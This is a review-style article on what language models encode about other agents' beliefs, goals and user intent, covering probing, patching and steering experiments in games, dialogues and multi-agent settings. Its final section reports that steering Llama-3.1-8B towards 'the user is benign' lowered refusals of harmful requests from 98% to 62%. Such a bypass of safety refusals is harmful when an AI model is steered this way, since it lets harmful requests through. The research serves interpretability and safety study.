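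Some of this evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. The base models needed a few worked examples in the prompt before they answered both kinds of question well. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models met the researchers' accuracy threshold for both kinds on only one of five samples of prompts, while the 14-billion-parameter model met it on all five. One control also failed in Qwen. Adding a belief router to a question that already asks about belief should change nothing, but it partly disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues attribute this to the slightly unnatural activations that the swap creates.

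### Stated beliefs and inferred ones

In another set of prompts, the model has to infer a character's belief. Anna and Ben paint the same cup different colours, Carol sees only one of them do it, and the model completes a sentence about what colour Carol thinks the cup is. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter Carol saw, the model's answer changed in about 99% of cases. When the text stated a character's belief outright, adding a sentence about who saw what almost never changed the answer.

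Stated and inferred beliefs end up in largely the same slot. In the base models, directions found with one kind of belief controlled answers about the other kind 74 to 97% as well as answers about their own. Transfer was less symmetrical in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where directions from stated beliefs controlled answers about inferred beliefs only 47% as well, while directions from inferred beliefs controlled answers about stated ones 89% as well. Steele and colleagues interpret the lookback as the process that works out an inferred belief, whose result then goes into the slot, whereas a stated belief goes in directly.

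There are also preliminary results on nested beliefs, meaning what one character thinks another believes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used the same slot for questions about nested beliefs as for questions about a single character's belief, but Qwen2.5-14B had a separate router for the nested questions.

### Paintings, dreams and yesterday

A cup's colour in a belief, a painting, a dream or the past can differ from its real colour now. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called such contexts *mental spaces* and argued that language builds them all by one operation. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), looked for something similar in three models with about 3 billion parameters each: Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B.

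The researchers covered nine kinds of context: paintings, beliefs, dreams, films, the past, yesterday, hypotheticals, possibilities and reported speech. For the swapping experiments they used a smaller set that included belief, painting and hypothetical contexts. They found the directions that controlled the answer in one kind of context and applied them unchanged to the others. On a scale where 0 means no better than random directions and 1 means as good as directions found for that context, transfer averaged 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon3. They had set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for claiming one shared mechanism, which Qwen and Falcon3 only just passed. Directions found with paintings transferred least well.

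Belief was no further from hypotheticals than from other contexts. A probe trained only on beliefs and facts may therefore learn to detect "not presented as real" instead of "believed by someone". It could then flag a negotiating agent as representing the buyer's beliefs when the agent is only considering what would happen if the buyer walked away. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the routers for two unreal contexts, such as a belief and a painting, are separate.

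### Where the two accounts meet

In both accounts, the model keeps a value separate from the information about whose it is or where it holds, and combines the two when it processes the question. When a belief has to be inferred, both accounts also have the model infer it from what the text says the character could see.

The two accounts seem to conflict over the token where the value appears. In the lookback account, the activation at "coffee" includes Carla's number. In the slot account, the directions that hold the colour carry no mark of belief. But Steele and colleagues trained a probe on the colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it perfectly distinguished colours in belief sentences from colours in reality sentences. The mark is therefore present at that token, in directions other than the slot's, which fits the idea of an address stored next to a payload. Steele and colleagues suggest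 that the router may be related to the lookback's pointer, but they haven't tested whether it works through the same attention matching.

The experiments also test different things. Prakash and colleagues had their model distinguish two characters, but never asked it to distinguish a container's real contents from what a character believed was inside. The router experiments contrast a belief with reality, and their main prompts have only one believer. Neither set of experiments shows how a model separates Anna's belief from Ben's when they disagree about the same cup, which anyone reading the beliefs of a group of agents would need to know.

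### Stored or assembled on demand

A model could keep a record of what each character believes and update it as the story goes on. A probe could then read Bob's belief at any later point. Or the model could store only the relevant facts, such as who handled which container and who saw whom, and work out a character's belief when a question requires it.

The most direct tests of this difference use boxes and objects instead of beliefs. Tang and colleagues gave CodeLlama-13B texts in which objects move in and out of seven boxes. Each text ended with a phrase like "Box 1 contains the", and they trained probes on the activation at the last word. Probes for which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time on mentioned objects, where chance is about 12%. Probes for whether each object was in the box named in the final phrase were right close to 90% of the time, where chance is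 50%. So the model had collected information about the named box without a full layout of the others.

Swapping the contents of two boxes gives a similar result. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, told models that box R held a rabbit and box S a sock, then that the contents were swapped, and asked what was in box R. They tested four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The models kept the original pairs after the swap instead of rewriting them. When the question came, they redirected it from R to S and retrieved "sock" from its original place in the text. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of answers right, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

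Beliefs probably work in a similar way, since the lookback that finds Carla's coffee closely resembles the one that finds the sock. The parts assembled on demand exist before the question, because a model's activation at one token depends only on that token and earlier ones. The activation at "coffee" is therefore the same whatever question follows.

For a probe, this makes both the token and the layer important. The table uses the layer ranges from Llama-3-70B.

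| Where the probe looks | What the patching results suggest it could find |
|---|---|
| "coffee", layers 33–38 | The numbers that link Carla, the cup and the coffee |
| The visibility sentence, layers 10–23 | That Bob can see Carla |
| End of a question about a character, layers 34–52 | Which drink is the answer, by number |
| End of a question about a character, after layer 56 | The name of the drink |

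A probe for the word "coffee" at layer 40 might find little, while a probe for "the second drink" at the same place would succeed. Someone who tried only the first probe could wrongly conclude that the model hadn't computed the character's belief.

### When nobody asks about the character

Suppose the restaurant story says that Bob can see Carla, but ends by asking for the bill for the two drinks to be written. Does the model represent Bob as believing that the cup contains coffee?

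The activation at "coffee" can't include this, because a later sentence, about what Bob sees, carries the link between Bob and Carla. In the experiments by Prakash and colleagues, the result of using that link appeared at the tokens of the question and answer, and the request for a bill has no such question. The model might still work out Bob's belief while writing the bill, but these experiments didn't test that, because every prompt ended with a question about a character.

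The companion paper by Steele and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Its texts give a cup one colour in reality and another in a belief, a painting or some other context, then end with "Consider the cup", with no question about its colour. At the last mention of the cup, probes on Qwen2.5-3B read the real colour with 96% accuracy and the colour in the painting with 94%, where chance is 25%. Across all nine contexts, including belief, accuracy for the unreal colour was between 89 and 95%. A belief that the text states outright can therefore be decoded even without a question about it.

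But this wasn't a lasting record of what someone believes about the cup. When the text also described a second object, that object's colours were almost as easy to read at the word "cup" as the cup's own. The cup's advantage was only 7 points in Qwen and 9 in Pythia, and it disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. In a long conversation between agents, far more text than that would separate one mention of a belief from the next.

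These beliefs were also stated outright, whereas Bob's has to be inferred. Zhu and colleagues trained probes on Mistral-7B that offer some evidence on inferred beliefs. The probes decoded Noor's belief fairly well after a plain statement about the milk, with no question about her. So a direct question isn't always necessary, though a statement about the pitcher may prompt some of the same computation as a question.

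In the conflict prompts of Steele and colleagues, though, the models completed the plain phrase "The cup is" with the real colour 75 to 100% of the time, depending on the model. By default, the models answer with the facts, and the character's belief has no visible effect.

An experiment could settle whether a model stores Bob's belief or works it out only when asked. The model would get the same story with three different endings: a question about Bob, a request for the bill, and a long stretch of unrelated text. If a probe could read Bob's belief after all three endings, and not only after the question, the model would be storing it. None of the experiments described here makes this comparison for an inferred belief.

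A researcher who needs a reading in the meantime could copy an agent's context, add "Bob believes the cup contains" and probe the copy at those words, where the belief is most likely to be represented. But the added words may cause the model to work out the belief, so the reading shows what the agent would answer if asked. The agent may have written the bill without computing anything about Bob.

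## Encoding a belief about someone and acting on it

A model can work out what its partner wants and still fail to act on it. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) illustrates this with a negotiation over food, water and firewood. The model correctly answers "firewood" when asked what the other party wants, but offers water when told simply to continue the negotiation. It makes a suitable offer when told to think about the other party's state of mind.

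To find where such failures arise, we need to separate three claims: that a probe can decode the belief, that the belief influences the action, and that the action is the one the belief recommends. Take a game in which you and an opponent each choose A or B at the same time, and you earn these points:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| You play A | 8 | 2 |
| You play B | 4 | 6 |

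If your opponent plays A 70% of the time, playing A earns you 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 points on average and playing B earns 4.6, so your best reply is A. For a model in your place, the belief about the opponent is decodable if a probe on the model's activations outputs 70%. The belief influences the model's action if altering the activations so that the probe outputs 30% makes the model play A less often. The action is the best reply to that belief if the model plays A.

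Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that encoding a belief about an opponent, acting on it and choosing the best reply do not always go together. A probe could predict an opponent's card from the activations of gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, better than guessing. But steering the model along the probe's direction brought its bets closer to the expected ones in only about half of trials, which is chance level. In Llama 3.1 70B, steering towards a different view of the opponent did change the model's moves, but the model gave the best reply much less probability when that action was labelled B than when it was labelled A. A model can also play the best reply with no belief about the opponent, if one action has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does.

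### Three games

Sobotka and colleagues tested three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B, on games where each player lacks some information.

| Game | What the model reads | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix game, two players, two actions | Both players' payoffs and all past moves | How often the opponent plays A |
| Generalized Kuhn Poker, three players, cards 1 to 20 | Its own card and all the bets | The other players' cards |
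| The Chameleon, four players | A category, 16 possible words and each player's one-word clue | Which player is the chameleon and, for the chameleon, the secret word |

In The Chameleon, everyone except the chameleon knows the secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then the players vote on who the chameleon is. In poker and The Chameleon, separate copies of the same model play all the roles. In the matrix games, the opponent chooses A or B with fixed probabilities. A program that also used fixed probabilities generated the model's "own" past moves, so the model reads a record of up to 30 rounds that it did not play and makes one decision.

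Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes on the activation at the last token before the model's action. They trained them to predict the opponent's probabilities, the opponent's card, the chameleon's identity or the Nash equilibrium of a matrix game without any history. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing strategy alone. For the secret word, they compared the activation with the model's own representations of the 16 words instead of training a probe. They also gave the model the same text and asked it to state its guess.

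The probes were more accurate than the model's stated guesses on four of the five targets. The secret word was the exception, probably because of the cruder method. The results were similar when the researchers changed the action labels or presented the matrix game as a decision by a company's chief executive.

This comparison gives the probe an advantage, though. In the matrix games, the probe was trained on 2,600 games labelled with the right answers, while the model had to guess without any examples. In poker, a probe can learn from such labels how copies of this particular model bet when they hold a strong card. The model had no chance to learn that, so its worse guesses don't prove that it had worked out the answer but failed to report it.

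### Who does the inference

The probe might also have computed the answer itself from traces of the past moves. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained another linear predictor directly on the past moves, payoffs and round number, plus the descriptions of the possible opponents when the prompt included them. They did this for Llama 3.1 70B in the matrix games.

The predictor did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's probability of playing A, since counting past moves is nearly enough. It stayed at chance when identifying the Nash equilibrium and which of two described types the opponent was, while the probe did much better. Like the rule for Noor's belief, both tasks require non-linear steps that a linear probe can't apply on its own, so the model must have done some of the computation. The check doesn't cover poker or The Chameleon, where a predictor trained on the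 bets or clues might do as well as the probe.

The opponent's type also became readable only partway through each model. Sobotka and colleagues measured how many bits it takes to transmit the correct types to someone who already has the activations. With two equally likely types, each label takes one bit without the activations. Activations from early layers didn't reduce this, but those from the best layer reduced it to about 0.54 bits for Llama and 0.83 for gpt-oss-20B. In Llama, the type became much easier to read around layer 30, and the model's coming action became easier to predict at layers 35 to 40. This order is consistent with the model identifying the opponent and then choosing, but the evidence is only correlational.

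### How the belief changes with new evidence

Suppose the prompt describes two types of opponent. Type 1 plays A with probability 0.28 and type 2 with probability 0.63. After each move, Bayes' rule fixes how far the odds between the types should shift:

expected update = ln [ P(move | type 1) / P(move | type 2) ]

If b is the decoded probability of type 1, the shift in the model's belief is

observed update = ln [ b / (1 − b) ] after the move − ln [ b / (1 − b) ] before it

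Suppose the probe gives type 1 a probability of 50%, and then the opponent plays A. The expected update is ln(0.28/0.63) = −0.81, which lowers the probability of type 1 to 31%. If the probe now gives 40%, the observed update is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, which is in the right direction but half the size. After a second A, the probability should be 16%, but a model that keeps updating at half size would be at 31%.

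The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between observed and expected updates across many games at the same round. Because a correlation ignores scale, it equals 1 even if every update is half as large as it should be. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the line through the points, which would be 0.5 in this example. In poker and The Chameleon, no formula gives the probability of a bet or a clue, so the researchers used the model's own probabilities for what a player with each possible card or role would do. In those games, the coefficient measures whether the model is consistent with its own expectations about players.

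Decoded beliefs followed Bayes' rule much better than stated ones in early rounds, then got worse. Their coefficient fell below half its starting value by round 10 in the matrix games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. In Llama, the slope fell from near 1, so the model increasingly underreacted to new evidence. Stated beliefs also got worse, though more slowly in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason in writing before they answer.

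One possible cause is that the model keeps a running share of A moves instead of adding up evidence. The twentieth move changes a running share about half as much as the tenth, whereas under Bayes' rule a given move shifts the log odds by the same amount however late it comes. The probe for the opponent's strategy barely beat a predictor that could count moves, which fits this explanation.

The model's record of past moves is also uneven. When Sobotka and colleagues trained probes to read individual past moves from Llama at round 15, the opponent's first and last moves were the easiest to decode and the middle ones the hardest. They suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start, cheating in the middle and cooperating again near the end.

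### From the belief to the move

Sobotka and colleagues tested influence by steering each model along its probe's direction, for example towards "the opponent holds a higher card". They compared the resulting action probabilities with those the same model produced when the opponent really did hold a higher card and had bet accordingly. They counted a trial as a success if steering moved the model's probabilities closer to the comparison probabilities.

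In the matrix games, steering succeeded in around 70% of trials, against 50% for chance. The success rate doesn't measure how far the probabilities moved. If a model plays A 40% of the time normally and 70% in the comparison case, a steered model that plays A 42% of the time counts as a success. In The Chameleon, steering did no better than chance, which Sobotka and colleagues attribute to their weak method for reading the secret word.

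They then calculated what each model would have scored in the matrix games by always playing the best reply to its own decoded belief. This would have beaten the model's actual score in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B covered only 34.4% of the distance between random play and the best possible play, and best replies to its decoded beliefs would have covered 96.2% of the rest. Sobotka and colleagues call this shortfall the *belief-action gap*, and they found it for stated beliefs too.

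The 95% is less dramatic than it sounds because Sobotka and colleagues compared a fixed best reply with the model's action probabilities, and a fixed best reply earns more than any mixture that sometimes picks the worse action. Even a model that played the right action 99% of the time would have room to improve in that game. So the figure mostly shows how often the decoded belief identifies the better action. The conclusion also held when the model always played its most probable action, but in that test only games in which it picked the worse action can show a gain.

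Most of Llama's shortfall seems to come from failing to compare payoffs, and much less of it from ignoring what its activations encode about the opponent. In half of all games with random payoffs, one action earns more whatever the opponent does. In one example prompt from the paper, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the opponent's move, and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so no belief about the opponent should change the choice. If payoffs and opponents' probabilities are spread evenly over their ranges, a player who ignored the record and assumed that the opponent plays A half the time would find the better action in about 86% of games. That player would cover about 87% of the distance between random and best play, compared with Llama's 34.4%.

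Llama's preference for the letter A is a clear example. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best reply to the decoded belief, but when B was the best reply, the probability it gave B was lower and varied widely. It still preferred A after the researchers listed B first in the prompt, so it was not simply choosing the first option. GPT-5.4 mini, a closed OpenAI model, leaned towards B instead.

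Sobotka and colleagues also wrote the decoded belief into the prompt as text. This changed the models' action probabilities a lot and reduced their preference for A, but it didn't consistently earn them more points. A belief in the prompt can therefore strongly influence a model's choices without leading it to choose the best action given that belief.

Newer models narrow the gap between belief and action in simple games. In 8.5% of games with two actions, GPT-5.4 mini would have earned a higher payoff by playing the best reply to its own stated beliefs. That share rose to 28.1% in games with three actions.

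### Good replies when the type is hard to read

If models chose their moves by first identifying the opponent's type, their play should get worse when the type is harder to decode. Sobotka and colleagues tested this with three versions of the matrix game.

In the easiest version, the prompt gave each type's probability of playing A, and probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. In the middle version, each type had separate probabilities for blue and red rounds, and accuracy fell below 65%. In the hardest, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to work out how such a player would behave. Accuracy was no better than in the middle version and sometimes close to chance. A small neural network used as a probe showed the same decline, so the linear probes weren't simply missing a type that was encoded nonlinearly.

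Play did not follow this pattern. The share of best replies fell from the easiest version to the middle one, then rose in the hardest to 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen3 32B, both higher than in the easiest. Sobotka and colleagues hypothesize that the models may choose directly from the past moves and payoffs, without identifying the type, or that the extra probabilities listed in the easier prompts may mislead them.

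The rules of the hardest version suggest another explanation. They have the model match the opponent's past moves to each type's equilibrium strategy, which implies that opponents play those strategies. The games are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, so when a player's equilibrium strategy mixes A and B, the mix makes both of the other player's actions earn the same. In the researchers' example prompt, type 2 should play A 70% of the time, and the model's two actions then each earn 6.14 points. The best-reply score would then depend on how the researchers broke ties. If the equilibrium strategy is a single action, the opponent plays it every round, and the best reply is easy to see from the record. In both cases, the model could score well without knowing the opponent's type.

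### Is a probe's output the model's belief?

Sobotka and colleagues define an *internal belief* as a linear probe's estimate of a hidden variable, read from the activation just before the model acts. They test these beliefs mainly for accuracy. They argue that Herrmann and Levinstein's other tests, such as coherence and use, are meant for questions without a known right answer, whereas the rules of a game supply one. Their definition doesn't assume that the model uses the estimate, because they want to measure whether it does.

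A critic could object that steering had a weak effect because the probe captures only part of what drives the model's choice, so the researchers steered along the wrong direction. The weak effect would then be little evidence about how well the model acts on its beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues answer that the accurate estimate is still present when the model chooses, in a form that later parts of the model could use, because each of them starts by applying a linear map to the activation. If the model doesn't use the estimate, they count that as the belief-action gap, whatever the reason. They add that the objection doesn't affect their payoff comparison, which involves no steering.

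This is good support for the claim that the activations contain useful information the model leaves unused, but weaker support for calling that information a belief. Later parts of the model apply linear maps learned in the model's own training, while the probe's map was learned from thousands of labelled examples of this particular game. The probe can therefore find information in the activations without the model believing it, just as a doctor can detect an illness in a patient's blood sample without the patient believing she is ill.

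Herrmann and Levinstein's test of use can distinguish encoding a belief from acting on it, which the accuracy test cannot. Llama's estimate of how often the opponent plays A passes the test of use weakly, because steering shifted Llama's moves more often than chance. gpt-oss-20B's representation of the opponent's card fails it, at least along the direction the researchers tried. The proposal to explain groups through agents' models of their partners depends on readings that pass this test.

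### Playing well with a poor picture of the opponent

Sobotka's games raise the question of whether success at a game is evidence of an accurate belief. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested this in *Beyond Successful Play* by scoring a model's points, forecasts and reported beliefs separately. They didn't look at activations, so their results concern what models say and do.

The game is a repeated form of hide-and-seek. In each of 50 rounds, both players choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's points are the reverse. The opponents are computer programs, and the more sophisticated ones estimate what the language model will do next and respond to that. In every round, the researchers can therefore look up the exact probability that the opponent will play 1 and the exact probability the opponent assigns to the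 model playing 1. A model that tracks the second probability has a nested belief.

Fine-tuning on examples of good moves improved play a lot. Against a program that models how other players learn, Qwen2.5-7B went from losing 13.5 points per match as seeker to gaining 2.3, and from losing 14.4 as hider to losing 1.2. Another fine-tuned version, which also wrote out its view of the opponent, improved in both roles. But on six recorded matches, its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 it would have got by always forecasting 50%.

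An inaccurate forecast can still lead to the best move, because that move depends only on whether the opponent is more likely to play 1 or 0. If the true probability that the opponent plays 1 is 55%, a seeker acting on a forecast of 95% correctly plays 1, even though the forecast's squared error is 0.16. A forecast of 50% has a squared error of only 0.0025 but gives the seeker no reason to choose either move.

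GPT-5.4, a larger closed model, could use an accurate belief when it had one. On 54 decisions from six recorded matches, it chose the better action 36 times when it relied on its own estimate of what the opponent expected, and 52 times when Xie and colleagues put the opponent's true expectation in the prompt. Expectations copied from other matches led to worse choices than the true ones, so the model was using the content of the belief, not just benefiting from an extra line in the prompt. In a separate set of 24 matches, GPT-5.4's own reports of what the opponent expected were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%.

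GPT-5.4 had difficulty mainly in inferring the belief from the history of play, while Sobotka's open-weight models had difficulty mostly in using the belief to choose a move. Differences between the tasks could explain this, as could the fact that GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering. Sobotka's opponents have fixed habits, so counting their past moves is nearly enough to predict them, and the hard part is weighing four payoffs. The hide-and-seek opponents adapt, but the right move is obvious once you know what they will do. In a smaller model, the step from forecast to move can fail even in hide-and-seek. When untrained Qwen2.5-7B wrote down a forecast of the opponent's next move and then the best action for itself, the action fit the forecast in only 394 of 1,000 decisions as seeker, but in 959 as hider.

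Training can make a model act on its forecasts without improving them. In one run, Xie and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B both for accurate forecasts and for acting consistently with them. Each step from forecast to final move became consistent in at least 99% of cases, but the forecasts were still worse than always predicting 50%, and the model still lost points on average.

### Training a model to use what it infers

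Li, Shi and Deng tried to train language models to use their social inferences when replying. They worked with Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on dialogues in which two speakers negotiate over supplies or one tries to persuade the other.

They first looked for the layers that hold information about the beliefs, desires and intentions of speakers in a dialogue. One instance of the model read the dialogue. They then inserted its activations from one layer into a second instance, which had to answer a question such as how much each speaker wants food, water and firewood. Answers were best with activations from the first few layers and got much worse with deeper ones. For one speaker's desires, Llama scored 41% with layer 2 and 2% with layer 24. They conclude from this, and from probes that also did best in early layers, that social information sits mainly there.

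That conclusion is doubtful. After the first layer, activations are still close to the words of the dialogue, so the second copy could do the inference itself. Layer 0 already gave 37%, almost as much as the 40% the model scored when run normally. The patching experiments on Bob and Carla also showed that Llama-3-70B assembled its answer about a character's belief in the middle and later layers.

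Li, Shi and Deng next trained small sets of extra weights in the early layers of the reading copy, so that the second copy, which they left unchanged, would answer the questions about the speakers correctly. This is called steering, although it doesn't add a vector during a run. Accuracy on the persuader's desires rose from 51% to 99% with layer 2. They then replaced the questions with an instruction to write the next line of the dialogue.

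Three graduate students scored the negotiation replies from 0 to 1. The table compares the untrained models with CoSToM and with a version that also has extra weights across all layers of the second copy.

| Model and method | Understanding of the partner | Coherence | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained across all layers | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
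| Llama-3-8B, CoSToM | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained across all layers | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CoSToM | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

CoSToM improved understanding of the partner the most. Its advantage in strategy was small for Llama, and GPT-5.1, judging the same replies, rated the version trained across all layers slightly higher on strategy. For Qwen, the gain in strategy was larger with every judge.

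Li, Shi and Deng's instruction for the negotiation task already tells the model to consider the other agent's desires and to show that it understands them, so the untrained models' low scores don't come from a generic instruction like the one in the firewood example.

The scores also can't show whether the model acted on its beliefs about the partner. The judges rated single replies to 100 dialogues, and no partner answered, so it's unknown whether the replies would have led to better deals. Under the scoring guide for understanding, replies get top marks for accurate, explicit statements about the partner's state of mind, such as "You believe that...", and zero if they have no psychological phrasing. A reply that said "I can see you really need firewood" and then offered water could score well for understanding.

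## What a model encodes about another's goals and intentions

A person's goal is harder to label than an opponent's hidden card in a card game, which has a definite value that researchers can train a probe to predict. In the story about Noor, what she saw settles what she should think is in the pitcher, but nothing comparable settles what a real person wants. Suppose a woman asks a travel agent for a flight to Rome. She might be going to a wedding, visiting her sister or looking at a flat, and the booking fits all three. She may also want to see Naples but never book the trip because she can't get time off. If she says she is travelling for work, she could be lying so that her employer pays.

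Researchers can give an agent a goal in a secret instruction, but the agent may read the instruction without deciding to follow it. Studies have therefore used various substitutes for the true goal:

- What the agent ends up doing. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, labelled an agent's goal as the place where it finished.
- Goals the researchers wrote. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave a simulated person several goals and hid some of them from the model.
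- Information on file. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, used facts about a user that a personalized assistant had available when it made its choices.
- The model's own answers. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, asked a model about its user and treated the replies as labels.

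An agent's final state doesn't show the goals it gave up or failed to reach. Goals that researchers write are correct by definition, but only for invented people. An assistant's files about a user and a model's answers about that user can both be wrong, so they only show what the system has recorded or inferred.

### Three agents and three landmarks

Matiisen's agents were small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. Three agents moved around a flat area with three landmarks. They scored best when each landmark had an agent close to it and none collided. The agents couldn't exchange messages, so each had to pick a landmark without being told which ones the others would take.

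At each step, an agent's network received 14 numbers giving its own position and velocity and the positions of the landmarks and the other two agents relative to itself. After 100,000 training episodes, Matiisen and colleagues recorded 4,000 more, each 25 steps long. For every step, they trained a linear decoder (also called a linear probe) to predict which landmark another agent would cover at the end of the episode. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

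On held-out episodes, decoders using the first hidden layer identified a partner's destination correctly 50 to 70% of the time. They beat chance from the first step and improved as the episode went on. Decoders using the raw input or the second hidden layer were less accurate, and decoders using the agent's chosen action did no better than chance. So the first layer had rearranged the input to make the destination easier to extract. Matiisen and colleagues suggest that the second layer loses some of this information because it is geared towards choosing the agent's own move.

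Calling this a reading of intentions is a bit generous. The networks had no memory, and their input left out the other agents' velocities, so an agent saw only where everyone was at that moment. It couldn't infer a partner's goal from its movement, only estimate where an agent in that position tends to end up. That would explain why decoding worked at the first step, and why it improved once the partners were closer to their landmarks. The researchers also didn't alter the hidden layer to check whether an agent's moves depended on this estimate.

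Under the standard training method, each agent usually went to the same landmark. Agent 3, for example, went to landmark 3 in 99% of successful episodes, so a decoder could score well by always giving the same answer. For the decoding results, the researchers therefore shuffled the order of the agents in every training episode, so that an agent couldn't identify its partners from the layout of its input.

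The agents also couldn't work with unfamiliar partners because they had favourite landmarks. To test this, Matiisen and colleagues put one agent trained by the standard method together with two programmed agents that always went straight to fixed landmarks, leaving one landmark free.

| Agent | How often it took landmark 1 / 2 / 3 with its training partners | Success when only landmark 1 / 2 / 3 was free |
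|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 74 / 25 / 1% | 65 / 42 / 3% |
| Agent 2 | 25 / 75 / 0% | 28 / 75 / 2% |
| Agent 3 | 1 / 0 / 99% | 5 / 2 / 78% |

The three trained agents covered all the landmarks together in 48% of episodes. With unfamiliar partners, agent 3 did better than that if its favourite landmark was free and almost always failed if it wasn't. It seems to have learned what its training partners usually did and didn't adapt when new partners behaved differently. Shuffling largely fixed this, and agents trained that way did about as well with the programmed partners as with each other. Training with several versions of each partner improved teamwork among trained agents but didn't help with unfamiliar ones. An agent's model of its partners can therefore be accurate for those it trained with but wrong for others.

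### Using the model's own answers as labels

A chatbot's most important partner is usually its user. Holmov's team studied what three open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, infer about theirs. They used about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts, and 13 attributes of the user. These include gender, income, emotional state and whether the user's intent is benign or adversarial. Their method, *Belief Self-Distillation*, works as follows:

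1. The model reads a conversation and then a multiple-choice question about the user, for example whether the user's underlying intent is "good-faith" or "abusive". The researchers record the probability it gives each option and average over several wordings and orders of the options. The result, b, is the label.
2. The model reads the same conversation without the question. The researchers take the activation h at the last token, which has 4,096 numbers, and a learned matrix A compresses it into 128 numbers: v = A·h.
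3. A second copy of the model receives the question but not the conversation. A learned matrix B adds the compressed vector to the copy's activation at the same layer: h′ = h + B·v.
4. The copy answers the question. Training adjusts A and B, but not the model, until the copy's probabilities b̂ are as close as possible to b.

The training measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ b · ln(b / b̂)

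D is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If the original model puts 80% on "benign" and 20% on "adversarial" and the copy puts 50% on each, D is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4), or about 0.19. The copy doesn't receive the conversation, so everything it gets right about this particular user has to come through the 128 numbers.

With these labels, the method measures what the model believes about its user. If a novelist asks about poisons and the model wrongly takes her for a poisoner, a probe that outputs "adversarial" counts as correct. The proposal to read partner models needs this kind of measurement, because an agent acts on its beliefs about a partner even if they are wrong.

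The compressed vector also comes from a conversation with no question about the user, yet it predicts how the model would answer such a question. So at least some of what the model infers about its user can be decoded before anyone asks. The user may be a special case, though, because the model is about to reply to that person. Inferring what Bob believes would help the model less when someone asks it to calculate a restaurant bill.

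Holmov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the model's answers from the 128 numbers, and compared them with probes trained on the full activation. They also tested whether they could change the model's answers. They averaged the compressed vectors for two groups, such as users the model classified as men and as women, and added the difference between the averages to new activations through B. They then counted how often the model's answer changed to the target. For comparison, they repeated this test with a difference computed from full activations and with a random vector.

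| Model | Probe accuracy, 128 numbers | Probe accuracy, full activation | Answers flipped, through B | Answers flipped, full activation | Answers flipped, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 80% | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75% | 79% | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 76% | 80% | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The compression loses little information, and the direction it learns is much better for steering. The flip rates are probably a little high, because the researchers report results at the best steering strength for each method, including the random one. In Llama, changing one attribute also flipped answers about the other 12 an average of 37% of the time, compared with 78% for the intended one.

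Probes trained on users who describe themselves worked poorly on users who don't. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts that open with lines like "Hi! I don't have much money". On similar prompts, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts every class equally. On natural conversations they scored between 0.39 and 0.43, where guessing would score 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on such conversations and 0.58 to 0.72 on the self-descriptions. Part of the drop may come from the labels, which are based on the model's opinion in the natural conversations and on what the user said in the self-descriptions. Still, a probe trained on agents that state their goals may fail on agents that don't, whose goals people most want to know.

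Agents in a group may also run on different models, so it would help if one model's readings carried over to another. Holmov and colleagues fitted a single rotation between the compressed vectors of two models, then used it to transfer vectors for users on whom the models disagreed. The receiving model's probe gave the sending model's answer in 53 to 54% of cases, compared with 30% for a random rotation.

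### Changing the intent and keeping the request

To find out whether the inferred intent affects what a model does, Holmov and colleagues looked at refusals in Llama-3.1-8B. They placed 390 prompts along the direction from "adversarial" to "benign" and used each prompt's position to predict whether the model would refuse it. The predictions were right 88% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.94. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

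They then steered the model along this direction while it read harmful requests from a standard test set. The requests themselves stayed the same.

| Steering | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Towards "the user is benign" | 62% |
| From "female" to "male" | 87% |
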